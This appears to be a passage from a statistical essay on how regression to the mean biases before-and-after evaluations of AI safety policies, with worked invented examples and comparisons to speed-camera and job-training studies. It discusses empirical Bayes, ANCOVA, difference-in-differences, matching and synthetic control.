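Real incidents are neither independent nor equally likely at all times, so their counts usually vary more than a Poisson distribution allows. Statisticians call this overdispersion. One viral trick can cause a dozen incidents in a week, and a popular new product can raise the rate for months. A simple way to allow for this is to multiply the Poisson variance by a factor φ:

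variance = φ × mean

If incidents always came in batches of three, φ would be 3. For the rise from 233 to 362 to fall within the ordinary range of chance, φ would have to be at least 7. A value that high is possible, since nobody has published one for the AI Incident Database, but the longer record also makes a chance fluctuation unlikely, because Stanford HAI reports that the yearly number stayed below 100 until 2022. The rise probably has other causes, and wider use of AI and more thorough reporting are obvious candidates. Stanford HAI also notes that the database keeps adding incidents to past years, so both totals are provisional.

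In Stanford HAI's monthly figures for the OECD's monitor, the average over the six months to January 2026 was 326 incidents a month, a pace of about 3,900 a year. If the counts followed a Poisson distribution with a constant rate, nearly every month would be within 36 of that average, but January's peak of 435 was 109 above it. An evaluator who used a plain Poisson model to test a policy's effect on these counts would mistake many ordinary surges in the news for statistically significant effects.

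Both databases cover AI in general, so a single developer's count is far smaller, and overdispersion makes it even less informative. With φ = 2, the invented developer's normal range would be about 40% wider than the Poisson model implies.

### Expert grades

The AI Safety Index averages grades from a panel of reviewers, so one reviewer's harshness can offset another's leniency. How reliable the average is depends on how much the reviewers disagree. The Future of Life Institute keeps individual grades confidential, which prevents outsiders from calculating a margin of error for any company's score. Some averages may also rest on only a few people, because not every reviewer grades every area.

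The study by Kirgis and colleagues gives an idea of how much disagreement is possible. Two research assistants graded the same chatbot replies with the same written definitions. Their grades correlated at 0.41 for individual behaviours, such as flattery, and at 0.52 for overall harmful and helpful behaviour. If the correlation between any two reviewers is r and their errors are independent, the reliability of an average over k reviewers is

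reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r = 0.52, reliability would be 0.76 with three reviewers and 0.88 with seven. Experts who grade companies may agree more than students who grade conversations, or they may agree less because the institute lets them decide how much to weight each indicator.

The assumption of independent errors is doubtful. All the reviewers read evidence that the institute collected, so if that evidence is misleading about a company, it will mislead the whole panel in the same direction. A similar problem affects panels of AI judges, as the title of *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) suggests. If the errors of any two judges correlate at 0.44, averaging nine judges is no more precise than averaging two independent ones.

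Reviewers' biases, whether shared or personal, do not necessarily cause regression to the mean, because they can persist between editions. Six of the seven reviewers also worked on the previous edition, and someone who distrusts a company will probably still distrust it six months later. The company's grade may be unfair both times, but it will be stable. Temporary errors come from changes in reviewers' mood and attention, from which evidence happened to be in the news, and from reviewers joining or leaving. Even small errors can change the ranking, because Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud are only 0.01 grade points apart, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind are 0.27 apart.

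### Estimating ρ

The most direct way to estimate ρ is to measure several developers at least twice while nothing changes. In an invented example, an evaluator tests four developers in two consecutive weeks, with new prompts each time:

| Developer | First failure rate (%) | Second failure rate (%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 11 | 9.5 |
| B | 14 | 12 | 13 |
| C | 12 | 13 | 12.5 |
| D | 20 | 18 | 19 |

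The transient variance is half the average squared difference between a developer's two scores, here (9 + 4 + 1 + 4) / 4 / 2 = 2.25. The variance of the four averages is 15.8, but an average of two scores still contains half the transient variance, so the variance of the underlying levels is 15.8 − 1.1, or 14.7. This gives

ρ = 14.7 / (14.7 + 2.25) = 0.87

With only four developers, the estimate is imprecise, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.17 to 0.99. More repetitions would improve the estimate of the transient variance, but a better estimate of how much underlying levels differ requires more developers, and there are few leading developers.

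If nobody has repeated the test, the standard error still gives an upper limit on ρ. If failure rates have a standard deviation of 3 points across developers, and each rate has a standard error of 1.7 points from sampling new prompts, sampling error accounts for about 3 of the total variance of 9. Then ρ is at most about 0.67, and less if judges or updates add noise. For incident counts, the transient variance is at least as large as the mean if incidents are at least as irregular as the Poisson model assumes. In that case, if developers average 8 incidents with a variance of 40, ρ is at most 1 − 8/40, or 0.8.

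To judge a policy over a year, an evaluator needs ρ over a year, but correlating last year's scores with this year's is not enough to estimate it. With only two scores per developer, the evaluator can't distinguish noise from real changes in safety. A correlation of 0.6, for example, could arise because the developers' underlying levels stayed the same and noise makes up 40% of the variance, or because the measurements are perfect and some developers became safer while others became less safe.

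The regression formula needs only the overall correlation, ρ, if no developer adopted a new policy between the two measurements. But the Future of Life Institute describes five of its nine companies as having published or updated their safety frameworks as legal deadlines approached. Some of the real change may therefore be the effect that the evaluator wants to measure, and a ρ that includes it would misstate how much regression to expect without the policy.

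A third year helps to separate the two explanations. Noise lowers the correlation between any two years equally, however far apart they are, whereas real changes accumulate and lower it more over two years than over one. If the metric is equally noisy every year, and a developer's next underlying level depends only on its current one, then

share of variance that is not noise = r₁₂ × r₂₃ / r₁₃

where r₁₂ is the correlation between the first and second years, and so on. With invented correlations of 0.6 between neighbouring years and 0.45 between the first and third, the share is 0.36 / 0.45, or 0.8. Noise would then make up only 20% of the variance, and real change would explain the rest of the gap between 0.6 and 1.

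No one appears to have published an estimate of ρ over a year for AI developers, whether for benchmark failure rates, expert grades or incident counts. The repeated tests by Larsen and Kaplan come closest, but they measure small open models over short periods. The AI Safety Index has had four editions, which is enough in principle for a calculation like the last one. But it covers at most nine companies, and nearly all of the leading ones changed their policies between editions.

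## How can regression to the mean be taken out of a before-and-after estimate?

Some remedies for regression to the mean don't require an estimate of ρ, which nobody seems to have for AI developers over a year. *Regression to the mean: what it is and how to deal with it* (Barnett, van der Pols and Dobson, 2005), a standard guide for medical researchers, discusses remedies in the design of a study and in the analysis of its results. A good design is usually safer than a correction in the analysis because it depends on fewer assumptions.

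The strongest remedy is to assign the intervention at random. Suppose a regulator takes the invented developers with failure scores above 60, who average 65.3, and applies a new rule to half of them by lottery. Regression alone should bring both halves down to about 59.2. If the half under the rule falls to 56.2 instead, the three-point difference between the halves is the estimated effect, and the regulator can calculate it without knowing ρ or the industry mean. The treated half's full fall of 9.1 points would still overstate the effect, because it includes regression. With only a handful of firms, a lottery can also put most of the truly unsafe ones in the same half by chance.

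Governments are unlikely to choose at random which leading developers to regulate. A company could give a new safeguard to a random half of its users, but this would measure the effect of the safeguard, not of the law that prompted it.

### A baseline that did not trigger the policy

Without a lottery, an evaluator can select developers on one measurement and use a later one as the "before" value, so that the regression happens before the policy starts. In the invented scores, the selected developers would average 59.2 on a retest before the policy, and 59.2 again after it if the policy had no effect. This is easy with a benchmark, because someone can rerun the test after a bad result, before the company changes anything.

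A retest removes all the regression only if the bad luck has ended by then and underlying levels stay the same. Suppose instead that scores correlate at 0.6 between neighbouring years but at only 0.45 over two years, because some firms' underlying levels change. The selected group's average would then fall from 65.3 to 59.2 at the retest and to 56.9 a year later, so a policy introduced after the retest would appear to lower it by 2.3 points even if the policy had no effect.

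Incident counts can't be retested, but an evaluator can leave out the period that led to the policy. Road safety researchers have tried this with Britain's speed cameras. Sites qualified partly on their recent collision record. One criterion, according to slides published by the International Transport Forum, was four fatal or serious collisions per kilometre in three years. Maher (2015), in *If we want safer roads, we need higher standards in casualty data*, describes a method that divides each site's history into four periods: before selection, the selection period, the wait for the camera, and the time after installation. The researcher discards the selection period and compares the earliest period with the last.

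Records usually show when a camera went up but not which years' collisions led officials to install it (the selection period). The transport researcher Richard Allsop at first estimated that cameras in nine areas had reduced fatal and serious collisions by 27%. He lowered the estimate to 22% after changing his assumption about the selection period, according to TransportXtra's *DfT endorses new method to measure speed camera impacts*. For London, Maher had to go back five years to avoid the selection period, and then found no significant effect. Evaluators of AI commitments will have the same problem, since companies rarely disclose which incidents led them to act.

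Averaging scores over a longer baseline reduces the influence of the bad year. Suppose a hypothetical developer scored 70 in the year that prompted a policy, and its expected next score is 62 without any policy effect. Its two previous scores should also average about 62, because regression to the mean applies to earlier scores as well as later ones. The mean of all three scores is 64.7, so regression accounts for 2.7 points of the before-and-after change, compared with 8 if the baseline is the bad year alone. Leaving out the 70 would remove the rest. However, a long baseline is useful only if the underlying level was stable. If a company replaces its models every few months, its score from three years ago is for a product that no longer exists.

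### Adjusting for the baseline

If there are untreated developers to compare with, an evaluator can estimate from the data how much of a bad score usually persists. Analysis of covariance (ANCOVA) fits the equation

second score = a + b × first score + c × treated

where "treated" is 1 for developers under the policy and 0 for the others. The coefficient c is the estimated effect, and b is the share of a difference in first scores that remains at the second measurement. Simply comparing the two groups' changes is equivalent to setting b to 1, as if nothing regressed.

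Vickers and Altman (2001), in *Analysing controlled trials with baseline and follow up measurements*, give an example from a clinical trial in which higher scores meant less pain and better function:

follow-up score = 24 + 0.71 × baseline score + 12.7 × treated

A patient who starts at 50 is predicted to score 59.5 at follow-up without the treatment and 72.2 with it. In a study without a control group, the 9.5-point gain predicted without treatment would have looked like a benefit of the treatment.

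ANCOVA can also introduce bias, depending on how the groups were formed. Suppose, as an invented example, that treated developers average 60 before the policy and untreated ones 50, that b = 0.6, and that the policy has no effect. If a regulator chose the treated developers from a single pool because of their bad scores, regression to the mean alone should narrow the gap from 10 points to 6. A comparison of changes would wrongly show a four-point improvement, whereas ANCOVA would correctly show no effect. If the treated developers are instead a different kind of company whose underlying levels are always ten points worse, the gap stays at 10. A comparison of changes then correctly shows no effect, and ANCOVA wrongly shows four points of harm.

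Two scores per firm aren't enough to tell which of these situations is real. Van Breukelen (2006), in *ANCOVA versus change from baseline had more power in randomized studies*, concludes that only ANCOVA is unbiased if treatment depends on the baseline score, but that comparing changes seems less biased for groups that already existed. In a study of depression, the two methods led to opposite conclusions about whether the treatment worked. Van Breukelen recommends two baseline measurements and two control groups for such cases, which would be hard to arrange in an industry with so few firms.

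It is even harder to find out whether a policy helps the worst developers most. If ρ = 0.6 and the policy has no effect, a developer that starts ten points worse than another will still improve by four points more on average. A popular correction, which Kelly and Price helped spread among biologists, adds 1 − ρ to the slope of the change in score against the starting score. Fontanari and Santos (2025), in *When correcting for regression to the mean is worse than no correction*, prove that this correction is accurate only if the treatment has the same effect on everyone. Otherwise it can create a pattern where none exists or hide a real one. An alternative that is unbiased in theory was too imprecise in small samples. Fontanari and Santos advise researchers to leave the slope uncorrected and test whether it is steeper than measurement error alone would make it, which again requires knowing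 how repeatable the measurements are.

### The empirical Bayes method

Shrinkage means moving a noisy measurement toward the group average in proportion to its unreliability. Road safety engineers use a version called empirical Bayes, which starts from the number of accidents expected at similar sites and adjusts it using the site's own record. Hauer (1990) explains the calculation in *Empirical Bayes Approach to the Estimation of "Unsafety"*. The example below applies it to an invented developer that had 12 incidents in the year before a commitment and 8 in the year after.

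1. Choose a reference group of comparable developers and count their incidents in the "before" year. Here all have equal exposure, and their counts have a mean of 6 and a variance of 15.
2. Subtract the part of the variance that comes from luck. Under the Poisson model this equals the mean, so the variance of the underlying rates is 15 − 6 = 9.
3. Give the developer's own count a weight of 9/(9 + 6) = 0.6 and the group mean the remaining 0.4.
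4. Combine the two: 0.6 × 12 + 0.4 × 6 = 9.6. This is the developer's expected level in the "before" year.
5. Adjust for trends and for changes in exposure. In this example there are none, so 9.6 is also the expected count for the second year without the commitment.
6. Compare the expected count with the actual one.

The raw fall from 12 to 8 is 33%, but the fall from 9.6 to 8 is only 17%. (The weight of 0.6 is the reliability ρ, so steps 3 and 4 are the regression formula in another form.)

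Chance could easily explain the remaining 17%. By Hauer's formula, the estimate of 9.6 has a standard error of √(0.6 × 9.6), or 2.4. The second year's count also varies by chance, so its difference from 9.6 has a standard deviation of √(2.4² + 9.6), or about 3.9. If the underlying rates follow a gamma distribution, as Hauer assumes, a developer like this one would have 8 or fewer incidents about 42% of the time without any commitment. The probability falls below 5% only for a count of 3 or fewer.

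Hauer works through a similar case, a Toronto intersection that had five collisions of one type in three years. A statistical model of 145 intersections predicted 0.24 for one with that much traffic, and the weighted average of this prediction and the intersection's own record was 0.93. The city then changed the traffic lights. The intersection had no such collisions the following year, and Hauer would have expected 0.4 without the change. Hauer draws no conclusion from a single intersection and suggests pooling many.

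### What the correction did to speed-camera results

British evaluations of speed cameras provide estimates with and without this correction:

| Evaluation | Outcome | Fall without correction | Fall with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| National programme, mobile urban cameras | Fatal or serious collisions | 51.6% | 17.6% |
| National programme, fixed urban cameras | Fatal or serious collisions | 38.9% | 23.5% |
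| Northumbria, 56 mobile camera sites | Casualties | 32% | 7% |
| North Yorkshire, 22 mobile camera sites | Casualties | 28% | 20% |
| North Yorkshire, 49 mobile camera sites | Casualties | 38% | about 36% |

The national figures cover 216 urban sites and come from Allsop's *The Effectiveness of Speed Cameras* (2010). Both columns allow for the national trend, so the difference between them is due to regression to the mean alone. The other figures come from a Newcastle University review in *Road Safety Enforcement Reviews* (York and North Yorkshire Road Safety Partnership, 2025). Their correction covers both regression to the mean and trend.

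In the national data, the correction lowered the estimated effect of mobile cameras on all injury collisions from 26.0% to 19.4%, a smaller change than for fatal and serious collisions. Fatal and serious collisions are rarer, so chance accounts for more of their variation.

In the latest North Yorkshire study, casualties fell by 130, from 339 to 209, and the researchers attributed about 120 of the 130 to the cameras. The correction may be small partly because they used five years of data before each camera, so a single bad year affected the baseline less. However, some of the five-year periods after installation included the pandemic, when there was less traffic. The researchers projected each site's trend from earlier years, so they may have attributed to the cameras some of the fall in casualties caused by lighter traffic.

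Allsop thought the national correction was too large. The reference group was ordinary roads with similar traffic, but officials had chosen camera sites for their history of speed-related collisions, and such roads are probably more dangerous than average even in a normal year. Allsop quotes another analyst who complained of being willing to correct for regression to the mean but lacking an appropriate mean to use.

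There was also direct evidence that the baseline years had been unusually bad. In four areas, camera sites had 757 fatal and serious cases in the three years before the baseline and 910 during the baseline, although the national trend implied a fall to about 681. When Allsop lowered the expected numbers to account for this, the estimated reduction in deaths and serious injuries from mobile urban cameras fell from 34.9% to 13.2%. Allsop concluded that the true figure was probably between 15% and 30%, so the cameras did work, but much of their apparent benefit was regression to the mean.

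### Applying the method to AI developers

Road engineers can draw on a large reference group. One of Hauer's examples includes about 10,000 American rail crossings with similar traits, whereas the AI Safety Index covers only nine companies.

With so few firms, nobody can estimate the variance well. If the invented mean of 6 and variance of 15 came from eight developers, a rough 95% confidence interval for the variance would run from about 7 to 62. The expected level could then be anywhere from 6.5 to 11.4, so the final count of 8 could be anything from a 23% rise to a 30% fall. In a small group, the sample variance can also be no larger than the mean, in which case the estimated variance of the underlying rates is zero and the method assigns every developer the group average, whatever its record. Idaho National Laboratory's *The Empirical Bayes Analysis as Implemented in RADS is Described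 Below*, a guide to estimating equipment failures at plants, calls this result "degenerate."

It is also unclear which AI developers are peers, because they differ in kind. A company whose chatbot posts on a social network, for example, has more public failures than one that sells coding tools to businesses. The table applies the method of Ostermann and colleagues to the developer with 12 incidents, using several plausible means and varying how much underlying rates differ within the group. The brackets compare the later count of 8 with each expected level. All the numbers are invented.

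| Group mean | Variance of underlying rates: 3 | Variance: 9 | Variance: 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 7.4 (+8%) | 9.5 (−16%) | 10.7 (−25%) |
| 6 | 8.0 (0%) | 9.6 (−17%) | 10.6 (−25%) |
| 9 | 9.8 (−18%) | 10.5 (−24%) | 11.1 (−28%) |

The result also depends on the Poisson assumption. If incidents cluster, so that the variance due to luck is twice what the Poisson model implies, then luck accounts for 12 of the original variance of 15. The developer's own count then gets a weight of only 0.2, the developer's expected level is 7.2, and a count of 8 is slightly worse than expected.

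The average may also change between the two years by more than any of these corrections. The AI Incident Database listed 55% more incidents for 2025 than for 2024. If the invented developer's incidents would have increased at the same rate without the policy, its expected count in the second year would be 14.9, and a count of 8 would be a fall of 46%. But the increase might come from new developers or more thorough reporting, and then it would be wrong to apply all of it to a firm that reporters already watched closely. Ignoring a trend can be just as misleading. Maher criticises Transport for London for announcing that deaths and serious injuries had fallen by 58% at its camera sites, when they had fallen by about as much across the whole city.

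### When the bad year was not bad luck

Shrinkage makes estimates more accurate on average over a group, but it can make the estimate for an unusual member worse. In the invented example, suppose the developer had launched a dangerous feature and its underlying level really was 12. The commitment then led the company to fix the feature, and the count fell to 8. The true effect is a reduction of four incidents, but the empirical Bayes estimate is only 1.6, because the method attributes the other 2.4 to bad luck that would have ended anyway. If the commitment had had no effect and the count had stayed at 12, the method would have made the commitment look harmful.

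Allsop suspected this over-correction in the camera studies. It is a particular danger with AI developers because their products change quickly, so a sudden rise in incidents may well reflect a lasting change. An evaluator should therefore examine what caused the incidents as well as count them. If most involved a trick that stopped working within weeks, a large correction is reasonable. If they involved a feature that was still in the product when the company signed, the raw count may be closer to the truth. Where the cause is unclear, it is more honest to report both results, here 17% and 33%, than to choose one.

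A longer record also helps, because luck becomes a less plausible explanation for a high count each year that the count stays high. If the invented developer had averaged 12 incidents a year over two years instead of one year, its own record would have a weight of 0.75, and its expected level would be 10.5. With four years at that average, its expected level would be 11.1.

### Long time series

An interrupted time series uses a long record to project what would have happened without the intervention. A common version fits

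metric = a + b × time + c × after + d × time since the intervention

where "after" is 0 before the intervention and 1 from then on. The coefficient c measures an immediate jump or drop, and d a change in the slope. *Evaluating the impact of healthcare interventions using routine data* (2019) distinguishes this design from studies that follow the same patients before and after they join a programme, often just after a health crisis. A time series of successive groups of patients avoids that kind of selection.

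But a time series still suffers from regression to the mean if a bad result at the end of the pre-policy data triggered the policy. Suppose a developer has 35 incidents a year for nine years and, by bad luck, 40 in the tenth, then signs a commitment. The ten-year average is 35.5, which as a forecast is only half an incident too high. A straight line fitted to the same years forecasts 37, because the last point tilts it upward. With only the last five years of data, the average is 36 but the line forecasts 39, so the counterfactual includes four of the five extra incidents. The simplest remedy is to fit the line without the year that triggered the policy. Glass could have left out all of 1955 and still had four years of data from before the Connecticut crackdown.

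Few safety metrics for AI developers have such a long record, and benchmarks often become too easy before anyone has used them for long. Incident databases offer monthly counts, but a developer with nine incidents a year has less than one a month, too few to show a trend. Even with a long series, an evaluator needs data on developers that the policy did not affect to separate the policy's effect from the effects of other changes in the same month.

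## When does difference-in-differences remove regression to the mean, and when does it let it in?

Difference-in-differences uses developers that a policy did not affect to estimate what would have happened to those it did. In an invented example, a law covers some developers (the treated developers) but not others (the comparison developers). The table gives each group's average failure score, where higher is worse, in the year before the law and the year after:

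| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treated developers | 60 | 52 | −8 |
| Comparison developers | 50 | 45 | −5 |
| Difference | 10 | 7 | −3 |

The estimated effect is the treated developers' change minus the comparison developers' change, which is −8 − (−5) = −3 points. A before-and-after comparison would attribute the full eight-point improvement to the law, although the comparison developers improved by five points without it. Comparing the two groups only after the law took effect would make the law look harmful, because the treated developers still score seven points worse.

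### Parallel trends

The estimate is right if the treated and comparison developers would have changed by the same average amount without the law. Economists call this assumption parallel trends. To see why it is enough, split the treated developers' change into two parts:

treated change = effect of the law + change they would have had without it

Subtracting the comparison developers' change from both sides gives

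estimate = effect of the law + (treated change without the law − comparison change)

Under parallel trends, the bracket is zero. In the example, the treated developers would have gone from 60 to 55 without the law. They actually scored 52, so the law improved their score by three points. This is the average effect on the developers the law covered, and it may not apply to the others. The derivation also assumes the law did not change anyone's score before it took effect. If developers began to comply a year early, the "before" score already contains part of the effect.

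Parallel trends does not require the groups to be alike. A fixed gap between them appears in both columns of the table and cancels out, as does a trend that appears in both rows. So does a change in scoring or exposure that moves both groups by the same amount. Transient variation is different. With "luck" standing for a group's average transient variation, a comparison with parallel underlying trends gives

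estimate = effect + (treated luck after − treated luck before) − (comparison luck after − comparison luck before)

The luck terms average to zero unless luck influenced which developers came under the policy. If a bad year led to the policy, the estimate includes the end of the bad luck in the policy's effect, as a before-and-after comparison does.

### When a bad score leads to the policy

In this invented example, a single population of developers has a mean score of 50 and a reliability ρ of 0.6, and the industry improves by five points a year. The developers that have just scored 65 sign a commitment that has no effect. An evaluator compares them with developers that scored 50 and did not sign.

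Of the signers' 15-point excess, 60% should persist, so their expected next score is 45 + 0.6 × 15, or 54. The comparison developers should score 45. The signers improve by 11 points and the others by 5, for an estimated effect of −6. The comparison group removed the shared trend but none of the regression to the mean, since its members had no bad luck to lose. The bias is

bias = −(1 − ρ) × (gap in scores before the policy)

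which is −0.4 × 15 here.

Comparing Connecticut with its neighbours removes any bad luck that the whole region shared in 1955, but not bad luck that only Connecticut had.

Economists know this problem from studies of job training. People often join a programme just after their earnings have dropped, for example because they lost a job, and some would have recovered anyway. This drop is called Ashenfelter's dip, after Orley Ashenfelter, who discussed it in 1978. Chabé-Ferret (2017) notes in *Should We Combine Difference In Differences with Conditioning on Pre-Treatment Outcomes?* that trainees also tend to earn less than other people in normal times. Difference-in-differences removes this permanent gap but counts the recovery from the dip as a benefit of training. The same problem arises when a developer signs a commitment after a scandal, except that its failure score has risen rather than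 fallen.

Whether parallel trends is believable therefore depends on how units came to be treated. Ghanem, Sant'Anna and Wüthrich (2022), in *Selection and parallel trends*, work out what the assumption requires for different kinds of selection. If units could have joined for any reason, including knowledge of their own future luck, parallel trends is guaranteed only if all their outcomes always change by the same amount. If they joined because of something about their past, such as a bad score, parallel trends requires that the best forecast of each unit's next outcome be its current outcome plus a shared change. Such a series is called a martingale. A developer's score would behave this way if every rise were permanent, in which case there would be no regression to the mean.

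Ghanem and colleagues show that when outcomes partly revert to the mean and the relationship is linear, the bias equals the departure from the martingale condition multiplied by the gap between the groups before the policy. In the invented example, the departure is −0.4 and the gap is 15, so the bias is −6. An evaluator who doesn't know ρ can still measure the gap, and a large gap means the bias could be large.

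They tested this on the National Supported Work programme, an American job-training scheme that assigned places at random, so researchers know roughly what its true effect was. Difference-in-differences with an outside comparison group gave a badly wrong estimate of that effect. The two groups' earnings were far apart before the programme, which made the estimate very sensitive to any regression to the mean. Adjusting for the participants' other characteristics narrowed the gap and reduced the bias.

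A comparison group that went through an equally bad period also removes the bias from regression to the mean. *Mean Reversion in Randomized Controlled Trials* (Alsan, Cawley and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial of a programme that treated diabetes with food. The trial admitted only patients with high HbA1c, a measure of blood sugar over recent months. HbA1c then fell significantly in both the treatment and control groups, and the estimated effect was nil. If the researchers had used diabetics with ordinary blood sugar for comparison, the programme would probably have looked successful. It may still have helped some people, since patients whose characteristics made them unlikely to improve on their own appeared to benefit.

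### Matching on past scores

Without a randomized trial, an evaluator can compare the signers with developers that also scored 65 but didn't sign. In the invented population, these should fall to 54 like the signers, so the estimate is zero, which is correct. Choosing comparison units that resemble the treated ones is called matching, and here it has the same effect as ANCOVA.

Like ANCOVA, matching can mislead if the two groups are different kinds of company. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that treated developers average 60 every year and comparison developers average 50, perhaps because the law covers only firms whose products attract more attacks. Within each group, ρ is 0.5. There is no trend, and the law has no effect. Without matching, the group averages stay at 60 and 50, so the estimate is correctly zero.

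An evaluator worried about the ten-point gap might keep only the developers in each group that scored 55. That score is unusually good for a treated developer, whose expected next score is 57.5, and unusually bad for a comparison developer, whose expected next score is 52.5. The treated developers get worse by 2.5 points while the others improve by 2.5, so the law appears to have done five points of harm. If the evaluator instead keeps all the treated developers and pairs them with comparison developers that scored 60, the comparison developers fall to 55 and the estimate is again +5. Whichever score the evaluator matches on, the bias is 1 − ρ times the gap between the groups' long-run averages.

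The two examples, in both of which the true effect is zero, come out as follows:

| Why developers came under the policy | Estimate without matching | Estimate with matching |
|---|---|---|
| A bad score, in a single population | −6 | 0 |
| A lasting difference between two populations | 0 | +5 |

In a 2018 debate among health researchers, Jamie Daw and Laura Hatfield simulated an intervention with no effect and found that matching on earlier outcomes could bias a difference-in-differences estimate that was correct without matching. Garrido, a health policy researcher who summarised the debate for the blog The Incidental Economist, gives the example of a counselling programme for bereaved spouses. Spouses at the hospitals that offer it are less satisfied with their care than spouses elsewhere, even before the death. Matching the two groups on satisfaction keeps unusually satisfied people from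 the first group and unusually dissatisfied people from the second. Both then drift back towards their own group's average, so the counselling seems to have lowered satisfaction.

*Well-Balanced or too Matchy-Matchy?* (Ryan, 2018), a commentary on their paper, cited evidence that seemed to contradict it. Matching had reduced bias in some simulations, including one in *Why We Should Not Be Indifferent to Specification Choices for Difference-in-Differences* (Ryan, Burgess and Dimick, 2015) that used data on the quality of care in American hospitals and an imaginary policy. In part of that simulation, a hospital's chance of coming under the policy depended on how well it had performed.

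Daw and Hatfield ran more simulations and traced the disagreement to how units came to be treated. Both sides' simulations were sound, but they addressed different questions. As Garrido explains, matching can help if all the units come from one population and are treated because of a poor result, as when a health system sends technical assistance to its worst-performing doctors. It can do harm if treatment depends on which population a unit belongs to, as with a policy that only some states adopt.

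The warning applies to matching on past outcomes and other characteristics that fluctuate. Matching on something stable, such as a developer's size or the kind of product it sells, does not select developers for their luck. In *Benefits and costs of matching prior to a Difference in Differences analysis*, Ham and Miratrix (2022) find that matching on observed, stable characteristics generally reduces bias.

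### When the trends were not parallel anyway

In the second example, parallel trends held before the evaluator matched any units. Often they don't hold, and then both estimates are biased. Ham and Miratrix compare the two biases in a model where treated and comparison units have a lasting, unmeasured difference whose effect on scores can change from year to year. Past scores partly reveal this difference, so matching on them removes some of the bias, in proportion to how reliable the scores are. But matching also makes the groups' starting scores equal, which leaves no earlier gap to subtract, so whatever remains of the hidden difference shows up in full in the later scores.

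For an invented case, let the treated developers be ten points worse before the policy, with a reliability of 0.8 within each group. Matching on the score then removes 80% of the real difference between the groups and leaves 20%. The policy has no effect, and the bias depends on how large the gap would be the following year:

| Gap the next year without matching | Bias without matching | Bias with matching |
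|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | +2 |
| 12.5 | +2.5 | +2.5 |
| 15 | +5 | +3 |

Matching is worthwhile only if the gap would have grown to more than 12.5 points. With a reliability of 0.5, the gap would have to double. Matching on several past scores helps because their average is more reliable than any one of them.

Ham and Miratrix applied their guidelines to a study of how losing a school's head affects pupils' mathematics scores, using data from 2,400 public schools in Missouri. Schools that lost their head had often been declining already, so the original researchers matched them with schools that had similar pupils and similar past results. Ham and Miratrix concluded that the matching had probably reduced the bias, and that the harm the study found was therefore more credible. An evaluator of AI policy could not easily apply these guidelines, because they require estimating reliability and the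 growth of the gap from many units.

Treated developers may be worse in general and also have had a bad year. Matching on past scores to correct for the bad year, then taking differences to remove the lasting gap, can still give a biased estimate. Chabé-Ferret proves this for a model with both kinds of selection, where luck also carries over partly from one year to the next. The combination works only where matching alone or differencing alone would have worked. In simulations of a job-training programme, its bias was about as large as the effects such programmes usually have.

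Chabé-Ferret instead recommends using outcomes from equally long before and after the treatment. Regression to the mean also runs backward in time, so with a yearly correlation of 0.6, the signers in the first example should have been nine points above the industry average the year before their bad year, and should be again the year after. An evaluator who takes those two years and skips the bad one gets an estimate of zero:

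| | Year before the bad year | Bad year | Year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industry average and comparison developers | 55 | 50 | 45 |
| Signers | 64 | 65 | 54 |
| Gap | 9 | 15 | 9 |

The symmetry is exact only under certain conditions, such as when the pattern of ups and downs is stable over time and the evaluator knows which year's result led to the decision. Even where the conditions failed in the simulations, this method was generally less biased than matching on one past outcome and then taking differences. It also came closer to the results of randomized trials of job training.

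Park and Sasaki (2026), in *Choosing A Headline Estimand from Matching, DID, and Hybrid Designs*, nevertheless defend combining matching with DID. They show that the combination gives an estimate between those of matching alone and DID alone if the treated units would have done worse without the treatment and if outcomes don't keep drifting further apart. Someone who must publish a single number and doesn't know which assumption is right can limit the largest possible error by choosing the middle estimate. This is compatible with Chabé-Ferret's proof, because the middle estimate can be the safest choice even if it is wrong.

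Park and Sasaki found that switching methods materially changed the estimates from several well-known studies of job training and education, sometimes reversing their sign. They advise researchers to report the other two estimates as bounds. For a failure score, difference-in-differences would usually give the more favourable bound and matching the less favourable one. In the first invented example, difference-in-differences gave −6 and matching gave 0; in the second, they gave 0 and +5. The true effect was zero in both examples, so it was at one end of the range each time.

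### Synthetic control

When a policy affects a single state or company, researchers often compare it with a combination of several others. The synthetic control method gives each untreated unit a weight of zero or more, with the weights adding up to 1, so that the weighted average follows the treated unit's past as closely as possible. The estimated effect is the gap between the treated unit and that average after the policy. A synthetic version of one AI developer might be 50% of one competitor, 30% of another and 20% of a third.

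This is also a form of matching on past outcomes and can have the same flaw. If the treated developer is normally worse than the others, the weights will favour competitors that happened to have bad years. Those competitors then improve, and the policy looks harmful or less useful than it was. Illenberger, Small and Shaw (2019), in *Regression to the Mean's Impact on the Synthetic Control Method*, measured how often this leads to false findings. They simulated one treated unit and 40 others, each measured four times before and four times after an imaginary policy that had no effect. They used a placebo test to judge whether an estimate was unusual, repeating the analysis as if each of the other units had been the treated one.

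At the usual 5% level, a sound method should find an effect in about 5% of such simulations, and ordinary difference-in-differences did. Synthetic control found an effect in 16% when the treated unit's mean was one standard deviation from the others', and in about 35% when it was three or four standard deviations away. At five standard deviations, the rate was 40% if successive measurements were uncorrelated and 18% if their correlation was 0.9. Matching with the single most similar unit was also biased but produced fewer false findings. Synthetic control averages over several units, which makes the estimate more precise without removing the bias, so a false effect is more likely to appear statistically significant.

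Illenberger and colleagues also propose a correction, in which they calculate how far each unit should regress and subtract the result from the estimate. They applied it to a well-known synthetic control study of California's Proposition 99, a 1988 measure that added a tax of 25 cents to a pack of cigarettes and paid for anti-tobacco advertising. The study compared California with a weighted average of 38 states that had no such programme. Without the correction, they estimated that Californians bought 21.25 fewer packs per person each year than they would have without the measure. The correction lowered this to 20.76. In the placebo test, the probability of an estimate at least that large rose from 2/39 (5%) to 4/39 (10%).

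Their conclusion that the original finding is not robust to regression to the mean seems too harsh. The estimate fell by only 2%, because cigarette sales are very stable from year to year (the estimated correlation was 0.93). The probability doubled because two more states now had estimates as large as California's, and even before the correction it was slightly above 0.05. Regression to the mean therefore weakens the statistical evidence for the effect but has little bearing on its estimated size. Safety metrics for AI developers are probably much less stable than cigarette sales, so a correction could matter far more for them.

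### Clean pre-trends

Researchers usually defend the parallel trends assumption by showing that the groups moved in parallel before the policy. This is useful evidence, but the assumption is about what would have happened afterwards without the policy, and a test of earlier years can miss a serious problem.

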